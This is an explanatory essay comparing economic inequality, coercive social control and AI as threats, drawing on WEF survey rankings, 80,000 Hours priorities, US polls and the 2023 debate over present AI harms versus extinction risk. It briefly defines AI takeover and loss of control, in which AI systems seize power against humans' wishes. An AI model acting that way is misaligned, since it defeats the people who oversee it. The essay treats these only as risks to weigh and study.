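# Comparing inequality, coercive social control and AI as threats to society

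## The three threats and the criteria for comparing them

Survey organisations, research groups and individual writers have ranked economic inequality, coercive social control and artificial intelligence (AI) differently as threats to society. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, the World Economic Forum surveyed people in government, business, universities and elsewhere. Of 33 risks, they ranked inequality seventh in severity for the two years to 2028, the erosion of human rights and civic freedoms eighth, and "adverse outcomes of AI" thirtieth. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, takes nearly the opposite view. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts loss of control of advanced AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, with the three nearly tied.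 Economic inequality has no entry of its own on the organisation's main list.

Only part of this disagreement is about facts. The Forum ranks risks by how severe respondents expect them to be over a stated period, while 80,000 Hours ranks problems by where one more person could do the most good. The Forum's ranking also changes when the same respondents are asked about a longer period. Over ten years, they put AI fifth and inequality seventh.

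### What the three names cover

Economic inequality is an uneven distribution of income or wealth. A useful comparison has to specify whether it means inequality within a country or across the world, because incomes can become more equal between countries while becoming less equal within them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes global income inequality as falling, though the gaps remain enormous. According to 80,000 Hours, someone on the US poverty line, at $15,650 a year in 2025, is richer than about 85% of the world's population and about twenty times richer than the poorest 800 million. Inequality also differs from poverty, since a country can be both equal and poor. Around ten million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage. 80,000 Hours ranks this harm, which it calls global health, but does not rank inequality.

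Coercive social control means rule by surveillance, censorship, threat and force, where the ruled have no effective way to object or to remove their rulers. How many people live under it depends on where one draws the line. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours, but a country can rig its elections without being a police state. The Forum's nearest category, the erosion of rights and freedoms, includes even milder things. The most extreme form is stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control over its people that lasts for many centuries or forever. No such regime has ever existed, so arguments about it concern the future, unlike arguments about censorship today. Extreme power concentration, in which a very small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, is closely related, although those few might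 in principle rule gently.

"AI risk" is the least precise of the three terms. It can mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against the wishes of humans. It can also mean misuse, in which AI systems obey users who want to do something terrible, such as create a new pathogen or carry out a human takeover, where one person or a small group uses AI to seize decisive power over everyone else. Or it can mean social effects that occur even if AI systems don't rebel and nobody intends harm. People may lose jobs and wages, or they may gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

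The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control, defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Job loss is a systemic risk. These categories don't exactly match the division above, since malfunctions also include misleading advice from chatbots.

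Many disputes arise because people have different AI threats in mind. Someone who thinks AI is a smaller threat than inequality may be picturing illustrators out of work, while someone who replies that AI could end everything is picturing a takeover, and both could be right. 80,000 Hours has separate entries for power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration, gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse. The Forum has one entry for all of them, and suggests that respondents may have ranked it low partly because they see AI as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or disinformation. A dictator's use of AI to watch a population falls under both misuse and coercive social control.

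### Criteria that describe the harm

Probability is the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period. Inequality already exists, so its probability is one. The probability of an AI takeover this century is lower, and people disagree widely about it.

People's intuitions respond poorly to the number of people a threat harms. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites a study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. Multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability gives its expected value. By this measure, a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people alive counts as saving 80 million lives, even though there is a 99% chance that the reduction would make no difference.

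Severity is how much each victim loses. Comparing it across different kinds of harm takes a lot of judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on one scale. Its top grade, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". (Lock-in is a situation that is very hard or impossible to reverse.) Saeri, Graham and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths, a hundred times the grade's threshold. Anyone who ranks dictatorship against job loss has to decide how to resolve that difference.

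Duration is how long the loss lasts. A recession and a caste system might reduce the same group's income by the same share, but the recession might last two years and the caste system centuries.

Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but far worse if future generations also count, because nobody would be left to have them. This difference motivates the term existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives the chance of a permanent loss through a catastrophe as the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the resulting loss is permanent. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance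 of happening, and humanity would then have a 5% chance of never recovering, the existential risk is 0.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that some researchers give priority to unlikely but extreme scenarios alongside present harms, because humanity could not learn from an existential mistake and build better safeguards. That seems a fair reason to give such scenarios extra weight, though not to think them likely.

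Urgency is how much harm comes from waiting. A Los Angeles Review of Books interview with the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes state risks, which people need to address as fast as possible, from transition risks, which they need to manage carefully. Asteroids are a state risk because the danger continues every year that humanity is unprotected. The arrival of very powerful AI looks more like a transition risk, because the danger comes from the change itself and rushing it may increase the danger. So a problem can be urgent, in that people must start work on it now, even if rushing doesn't help.

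Certainty of evidence is how well supported all the other estimates are, and it is separate from probability. There is excellent evidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but there may be almost none for a 50% estimate about AI in 2050. Economists can measure inequality from tax records and household surveys. For AI, Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Good evidence that a harm exists today does not establish how large it will be in fifty years, which is uncertain for inequality too.

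### What one more unit of effort achieves

A problem is neglected when few resources go to it. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a health charity that sends its treatments first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest, so later donations save fewer lives. Tractability is how much further effort would reduce a problem. Almost two thirds of ill health worldwide results in some way from ageing, and very few institutes work on its physical causes, but many scientists believe ageing is very hard to do anything about.

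80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives definitions under which these two criteria multiply with scale. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, so it already contains the number of people, the severity and the duration. Tractability (the framework's word is "solvability") is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on the resources already in place: where a hundred people work on a problem, one more is an increase of 1%, and where a million do, one more is an increase of a ten-thousandth of 1%. Then

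good done per extra unit of effort = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra unit of effort).

The intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the good that one more worker or dollar does. So the worst problem may not be the best one to work on. A smaller problem with a cheap remedy can be a better choice than a huge one that already has a million people working on it or barely responds to effort.

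The multiplication assumes diminishing returns, but 80,000 Hours allows that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, since the first few can make one another more useful. 80,000 Hours counts only tens of people directly focused on AI-enabled concentration of power, so neglectedness may be a poor guide there. The result also depends on how the problems are defined. Narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to rank above broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Comparing "loss of control of AI" with "inequality" gives the first an advantage because it is narrower.

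### Harms and risk factors

A threat can do damage directly, and it can also make other damage more likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls anything that raises existential risk an existential risk factor, whatever harm it does directly. He borrowed the idea from public health, where researchers classify ill health by disease but also estimate how much of the total, across all diseases, would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord's main example is war between great powers. The size of that factor is the amount by which total existential risk would fall if such a war could not happen.

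Inequality may make other threats worse. The World Economic Forum names it the most interconnected global risk of the next decade, one that fuels other risks as the social contract between citizens and governments falters. 80,000 Hours describes a loop in which concentrated wealth helps the richest gain political influence and prepare to seize power, and seizing power then makes it easier to amass wealth and control information. Neither causal claim comes with a measured effect. But if they are even partly right, a ranking based only on the hardship inequality causes directly will place it too low.

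Adding the scores for the three threats can count the same harm twice. A smoker who dies of lung cancer belongs in the totals for both cancer and smoking, so adding those totals counts one death twice. Similarly, if inequality helps a dictator take office, the suffering under the dictatorship can be counted under both inequality and coercive social control.

Loose categories produce the same error even without a causal link. One of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked experts about was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which combines concentrated power and inequality. They also note that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their headings. Their experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These probabilities can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe,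 because the sum would be at least 180%. If each risk were exactly 10% and all were independent, that chance would be about 85%; if the same event would set off all of them, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the joint figure, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Threat A is certain and reduces the welfare of one billion people by a tenth for 50 years. That is a loss of 5 billion person-years, where a person-year is the full value of one year of life to one person. Threat B has a 1% chance of happening, and if it happens, eight billion people permanently lose all their welfare. Its expected loss is 80 million person-years for each year one chooses to count.

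B is the greater threat only if we count its harm over more than 62.5 years. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore rank the threats differently. Over 50 years A is greater, but over a century B is, at 8 billion person-years against 5 billion. Reversibility matters just as much. If people recovered fully from B after 50 years, its expected harm would stop at 4 billion person-years, and A would remain the greater threat however far ahead we looked.

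Suppose a fixed sum of new spending would remove either 0.1% of A or 0.01% of B. Over a century, it would save 5 million person-years if spent on A and 0.8 million if spent on B. A is therefore the better use of the money, even though B is the worse threat. Spending on B would save more only if we counted person-years over more than 625 years.

Finally, suppose that A is a risk factor for B, and that without A the chance of B would be 0.8% instead of 1%. Over a century, A then accounts for 1.6 billion of the 8 billion person-years lost to B, so abolishing A would save 6.6 billion person-years rather than 5 billion. Abolishing B would still save 8 billion. Adding the two savings gives 14.6 billion, which is more than the 13 billion lost to both threats because the 1.6 billion is counted twice.

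## How experts and the public rank the threats in surveys

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked the same people about inequality, the loss of freedoms and AI, so their answers can be compared directly. It surveyed people in its own network between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, after removing duplicates, near-empty forms and forms completed within two minutes.

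The Forum defines the 33 global risks on its list as possible events or conditions that would each harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. Respondents first picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026. They then estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on a scale from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

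Five of the 33 risks bear most directly on the three threats:

| Risk | Share picking it as the likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | 3% (10th) | 7th | 7th |
| Erosion of human rights or civic freedoms | 4% (7th) | 8th | 16th |
| Censorship and surveillance | 1% (28th) | 14th | 15th |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 2% (12th) | 15th | 11th |
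| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% (8th) | 30th | 5th |

AI rises 25 places between the two periods, more than any other risk. The erosion of rights falls eight places because the scores for AI, biodiversity loss and several other risks rise more. Its own score holds steady or rises, since the only risk respondents expect to become less severe over the longer period is geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rival countries.

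### What the items cover

The Forum defines inequality broadly, as "present or perceived" disparities in income, wealth or assets, both within and between countries, including persistent poverty. People worried about billionaires and people worried about famine could both give it a high score. The AI item is even broader, covering any negative consequence of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies.

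The Forum has no item for coercive social control, and none that describes a government its people cannot remove. The closest item is the erosion of rights, which includes the loss of free expression, peaceful assembly and privacy, but also of the right to work and education. The Forum lists "censorship and surveillance" separately, under technology, and defines it as observing people or suppressing information so broadly that it significantly infringes their rights. Both definitions mention privacy. The concentration item covers minerals, materials and technologies held by a few people, companies or states that can control access and dictate prices. The Forum classes this form of power as an economic risk and puts coups under armed conflict.

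Splitting control into several items affects the two kinds of question differently. When respondents can pick only one risk, similar items split the vote. Rights, censorship and concentration together received about 7%, about the same as societal polarization, which ranks fourth, and misinformation, which ranks fifth. But other threats are split too. Adding the shares for lack of economic opportunity and poor public services would double inequality's 3%.

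Severity scores aren't split between items this way, because a respondent can give every item a 7. A combined item should score at least as high as its worst part, since it would include everything in that part. A single item covering both rights and censorship should therefore rank eighth or better over two years and fifteenth or better over ten. The separate items may still understate how badly respondents would rate a regime that combined surveillance, censorship and the loss of every other freedom, because nobody asked them about that combination.

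### Two questions, two places for AI

The same respondents ranked AI 30th for severity over two years, but eighth, ahead of inequality, when asked to pick the most likely crisis of 2026. The severity ranking averages everyone's ratings, so a risk that most people think minor will score low even if a few think it extremely serious. The 2026 ranking counts only the people who picked each risk. About fifty people (4%) picked AI and about forty (3%) picked inequality, which is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

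The wording of the pick-one question also makes respondents less likely to choose inequality, because inequality can do great harm for decades without causing a recognisable crisis in any particular year.

The severity question is ambiguous. "Likely impact" could mean how bad the event would be if it happened, or how bad it would be after allowing for the chance that it won't. The Forum doesn't ask for the probability separately. A respondent who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone within ten years and will otherwise do little harm might reasonably answer 7 on the first reading or 2 on the second.

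The scale also stops at 7. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can rate it no higher than that, and someone else may give pollution a 7 while expecting far less harm. The expected-value calculations that put AI first for 80,000 Hours depend on this difference in harm, which the scale can't record. So the Forum's ranking doesn't mean its respondents have rejected those calculations.

### How close the scores are

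Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. In the ten-year ranking, AI is fifth and inequality is seventh, but their average scores differ by at most 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. AI averages 5.28 and societal polarization, in ninth place, averages 5.12, so inequality must lie between them.

The scores further down the list are just as close. Geoeconomic confrontation ranks 19th over ten years with 4.57, fourteen places and 0.71 points below AI, or about 0.05 points a place. At most 1,105 people scored any one risk. Judging by the published spread of answers on AI, the average from a random sample of that size would typically be about 0.05 points away from the average one would get by asking everybody (the standard error). A difference of one or two places, such as that between censorship (15th) and rights (16th), therefore means very little.

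AI's low ranking over two years is better supported. Polarization ranks third with a score of 4.65, while AI ranks 30th with 3.50. Inequality ranks seventh and probably scores about a point higher than AI. Respondents clearly considered inequality a more severe problem than AI for the years to 2028, but rated the two roughly equal for the years to 2036.

### What "most interconnected" means

Respondents named inequality the most interconnected global risk for the second year running, although they ranked it only seventh for severity. To measure the links, the Forum showed each respondent ten risks, chosen at random from the 33, and asked them to pick up to five other risks that each was likely to trigger. In all, 934 people named at least one link, so an average of at most 283 people considered each risk's consequences.

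The Forum then counted every link that involved a risk, in both directions, so a risk can rank first because it causes many others, because many others cause it, or both. For example, respondents thought that polarization contributes to inequality, and that link adds to inequality's total just as a link from inequality to polarization would. The Forum writes that inequality is "fuelling other global risks", but the total it used to name inequality the most interconnected risk cannot establish that, because it would be equally high if inequality were mainly a result of the other risks.

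The count also leaves out the strength of each effect. A respondent who thinks inequality slightly raises the chance of riots records the same link as one who thinks it makes them certain. People may also name inequality often because it comes easily to mind as a cause of nearly everything. A high rank for interconnection does not imply a high rank for severity. Economic downturn came a close second for interconnection but ranked 11th for severity over two years and 24th over ten.

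Still, the result is a reason for caution about inequality's seventh place. If inequality helps to cause other harms, as many writers argue, seventh is too low unless respondents took those effects into account when they scored it. We can't tell from the Forum's question whether they did.

### Who answered

Most of the Forum's respondents, whom it calls leaders and experts, are not experts on the particular risks. Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and about 10% each from government and international organisations. Europe and Northern America supplied 56%, while Southern Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the world's poorest people live, together supplied less than 13%. Six in ten were men, and 11% were under 30. The Forum weights all respondents equally and doesn't adjust the sample to match the world's population.

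It is unclear how respondents' prosperity affects the ranking. They may underrate inequality because they don't suffer from it, or overrate it because they hear about it constantly at conferences. They differ more clearly from specialists on AI. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, while the Forum's respondents put AI near the bottom of their two-year list. The Forum's respondents answered in the summer of 2025, so by December 2026 their short-term view of this fast-moving technology was well over a year old.

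A much larger survey shows how much the ranking depends on who is asked and which country they are asked about. Between March and June 2025, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business executives in 116 economies to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years from a list of 34. AI made the top five in 20 countries and came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam. Inequality made the top five in at least 21 countries and came first in Chad. The erosion of rights made the top five in at least five countries, including El Salvador and Türkiye, and came first in Tanzania. Executives in the United States ranked AI fourth, and neither inequality nor the erosion of rights made their top five.

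Executives asked about risks to their own country rank AI and inequality about level, whereas global respondents asked about the same period put them 23 places apart. Part of the reason is that the executives each pick five risks, which favours risks that some people feel strongly about. Executives also think of their own businesses, which AI could disrupt within two years.

Executives named a lack of economic opportunity or unemployment far more often than inequality. It made the top five in 72 countries and came first in 27. In South Africa, one of the most unequal countries in the world, executives chose unemployment, poor public services, crime, failing infrastructure and economic downturn. People elsewhere might describe several of these as inequality, so inequality ranks modestly on such lists partly because respondents can choose related items instead.

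### Whether past editions foresaw events

Earlier rankings have a mixed record of anticipating what happened next, which limits how much that record can support trust in the current one. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) compares its last five editions. The 2023 edition put the cost-of-living crisis first for the following two years, but global inflation had already surged in 2021 and 2022. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from ninth in the 2025 edition's two-year ranking to first in the 2026 edition, after a year of turmoil over trade policy. In both cases, respondents seem to have expected recent events to continue.

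Respondents anticipated geoeconomic confrontation better in the longer-term lists. They ranked it ninth over ten years in both 2022 and 2023, well before it reached the top of the short-term list. In 2022 they also ranked harmful technological advances eighth over ten years. This is some evidence that respondents can identify a danger early when asked about the next ten years, and AI's fifth place may be another case. But the top of a list of 33 risks will contain a few that later grow, and two examples are too few to show whether respondents did better than chance.

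A severity score such as AI's 5.28 can't be tested more strictly, because it doesn't predict any event that could show it to be right or wrong. By contrast, if a forecaster repeatedly gives events a 20% chance, one can check whether about a fifth of them happen. The Forum says that its report does not offer predictions, and the ranking seems best read as a record of what a well-connected group of people feared in 2025.

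### What the public says about AI

Polls show widespread public worry about AI, at least in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly.

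Other pollsters get similar totals, though partly by coincidence, because the questions are worded differently. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents chose "too quickly" in a survey of 17 to 23 February. But Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone. Among Pew respondents who expressed an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in early May.

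Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them. He also found that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one, so the sizes of the groups depend heavily on the options. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. Gallup also found only 9% giving a positive answer.

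Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. That doesn't show how many of them fear extinction, since people may also want human control to prevent smaller accidents. Researchers have run experiments to test whether thinking about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

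Opinion on how serious AI's risks are varies more by party than the totals for people who think AI is moving too fast suggest. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. So a majority of Republicans may think AI is moving too fast, while fewer than a third think its risks are very serious.

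These results come from Americans, a small and unusual part of the world's public, and don't show that people in general fear AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Fear tends to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

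### Concern and priority

None of these questions compares AI with inequality or threats to democracy. They measure how much something worries people, but ranking threats requires knowing whether it worries them more than other things do. Someone can be very concerned about AI and still give it low priority because other things worry them more.

Suppose that 73 out of 100 people are concerned about AI. If 70 of them are more concerned about rent, healthcare or crime, only three will name AI when a pollster asks for the most important problem. Newspapers could then correctly report both that nearly three quarters of people are concerned about AI and that almost nobody considers it the most important problem.

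Responses to AP-NORC's policy questions show how easily people can worry about many things at once. About as many adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting the country's workers as keeping AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. Because respondents rated each aim separately, the poll doesn't show which aims they would drop if the government couldn't pursue them all.

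The Forum's respondents gave AI an average severity of 5.28 out of 7 over ten years, close to the highest on the list, but only 4% picked it as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The difference is partly due to the time periods, because many respondents expect AI to become dangerous later. It is also partly due to the form of the question, because with 33 risks to choose from, even the most popular choice, geoeconomic confrontation, got only 18%.

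Measures of concern are more useful for judging whether a new safety law would be unpopular, and measures of priority for deciding what to campaign on. Eight in ten people want human control of AI, which suggests that a government could regulate it without much public resistance, but not that many people would change their vote over it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, so a worried voter has no obvious party to reward.

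How highly people rank a problem is also a poor guide to how large a threat it is. People tend to name what is hurting them now, which favours prices and jobs over anything that might happen in 2040. This gives inequality, or at least hardship, an advantage over AI on any list of top problems, as the two-year horizon does in the Forum's survey.

Even a well-designed single list would have trouble separating AI from inequality, because many people fear AI for economic reasons. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and members of Generation Z were the most pessimistic. Americans also expect high earners and technology giants to gain from AI while low-paid workers are at risk, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*, which draws on Economist/YouGov data.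 Someone who thinks AI will take their job and enrich its owners could choose either "AI" or "inequality" to express the same concern.

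## The 2023 dispute over present harms and extinction

In 2023 AI researchers argued in public over which of the technology's dangers deserved attention. Signatories of two appeals warned that humans might lose control of AI. Critics replied that discrimination, the exploitation of workers and the power of a few companies were existing problems and should come first. The dispute was partly a comparison of inequality with AI takeover, since many of the harms the critics listed were inequalities that AI makes worse.

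### The appeals and the replies

In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. More than 30,000 people had signed by the end of the year, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023).

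The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and a concentration of power that worsens social inequities. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the software.

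On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). A philosopher and two computer scientists, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity but thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. In June *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

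The critics' objections depend on different facts, so one can fail while another holds.

### Certain harms and speculative ones

Gebru and colleagues called the dangers in the letter hypothetical and the harms on their own list real and present. In 2023 they were right about both. But it doesn't follow that the present harms are greater, because ranking them also depends on how large each harm would be. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, is named for the opposing principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously.

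*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or four million if the researchers overestimated the risk a hundredfold.

The weak point of this calculation is the 5%, because nobody can check it against past cases and experts on training neural networks aren't necessarily experts on the end of civilisation. Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called such probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy" in the title of a 2024 essay. They have a point, but an unreliable estimate doesn't mean the true probability is small. Such an estimate seems to justify research and cheap precautions more easily than expensive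 measures against a danger that may turn out to be imaginary.

The critics also left a gap, because neither of the 2023 replies estimates how many people AI's present harms affect, or how badly. Someone could accept every harm on Gebru and colleagues' list and still not know whether the total was large compared with the harm from malaria, let alone with a small chance of extinction.

### Urgency

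Lazar and colleagues framed their argument about timing as a dilemma. If the signatories thought that existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. If they instead thought that a runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee, they should have given priority to the harms that people could reduce now.

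The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a distant danger can need early work. If researchers needed ten years to learn how to control very powerful AI and companies built it in eight, the research would finish two years late even if it started immediately, and later still if researchers waited until the threat was close. When to start depends on how the time left compares with the time needed, and in 2023 nobody knew either.

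Lazar and colleagues had a better argument for starting with the present. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI risks if it won't do the hard work on current ones. Regulators who have learned to inspect hiring software may be better at inspecting more dangerous AI. If so, work on present harms also helps prepare for later ones, and the two priorities conflict less.

They also said that a "rogue human" using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and far sooner. That may well be true, but it's an argument for worrying about one catastrophe more than another, and gives no reason to put discrimination or bad working conditions first.

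### Whether one worry crowds out another

Many critics thought that talk of extinction did damage by drawing attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

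The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability of causing it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, the same headlines should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change compared with control | Adjusted p-value |
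|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

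A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and a few would look significant by luck. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It didn't recur in the third study, whose result, judging by the published figures, is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a large distraction effect on that measure but not a small one. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because participants in the second study rated one statement of each type and those in the third rated them all.

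Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction. The ten-point scale probably has the same ceiling problem as the World Economic Forum's seven-point scale.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants rated the dangers right after one short reading. As in the opinion polls, participants could also rate both dangers highly, but a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose.

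*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as support for a general presumption that claims of distraction are false. The actions of governments and funders in 2023 are more relevant, and they were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, so at least some legislators were alert to the risk of distraction.

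The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Talk of extinction evidently didn't stop Ford from funding the institute, though nobody knows what the institute would have received if the two appeals had never appeared.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

Some critics questioned the motives behind the warnings, or at least their effects. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another "Stochastic Parrots" co-author, said that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor. Lazar and colleagues noted that the industry leaders who signed the May statement were best placed to use AI to gain power and wealth, and that the regulations they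 proposed would strengthen their position. For instance, a giant company could absorb the expense of a licensing scheme that might put a small competitor out of business. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* adds that talk of extinction helps companies recruit staff and attract investors because it makes their products seem very powerful.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) applies the same suspicion to claims that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of such a speed-up at Anthropic less than two weeks before the company was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

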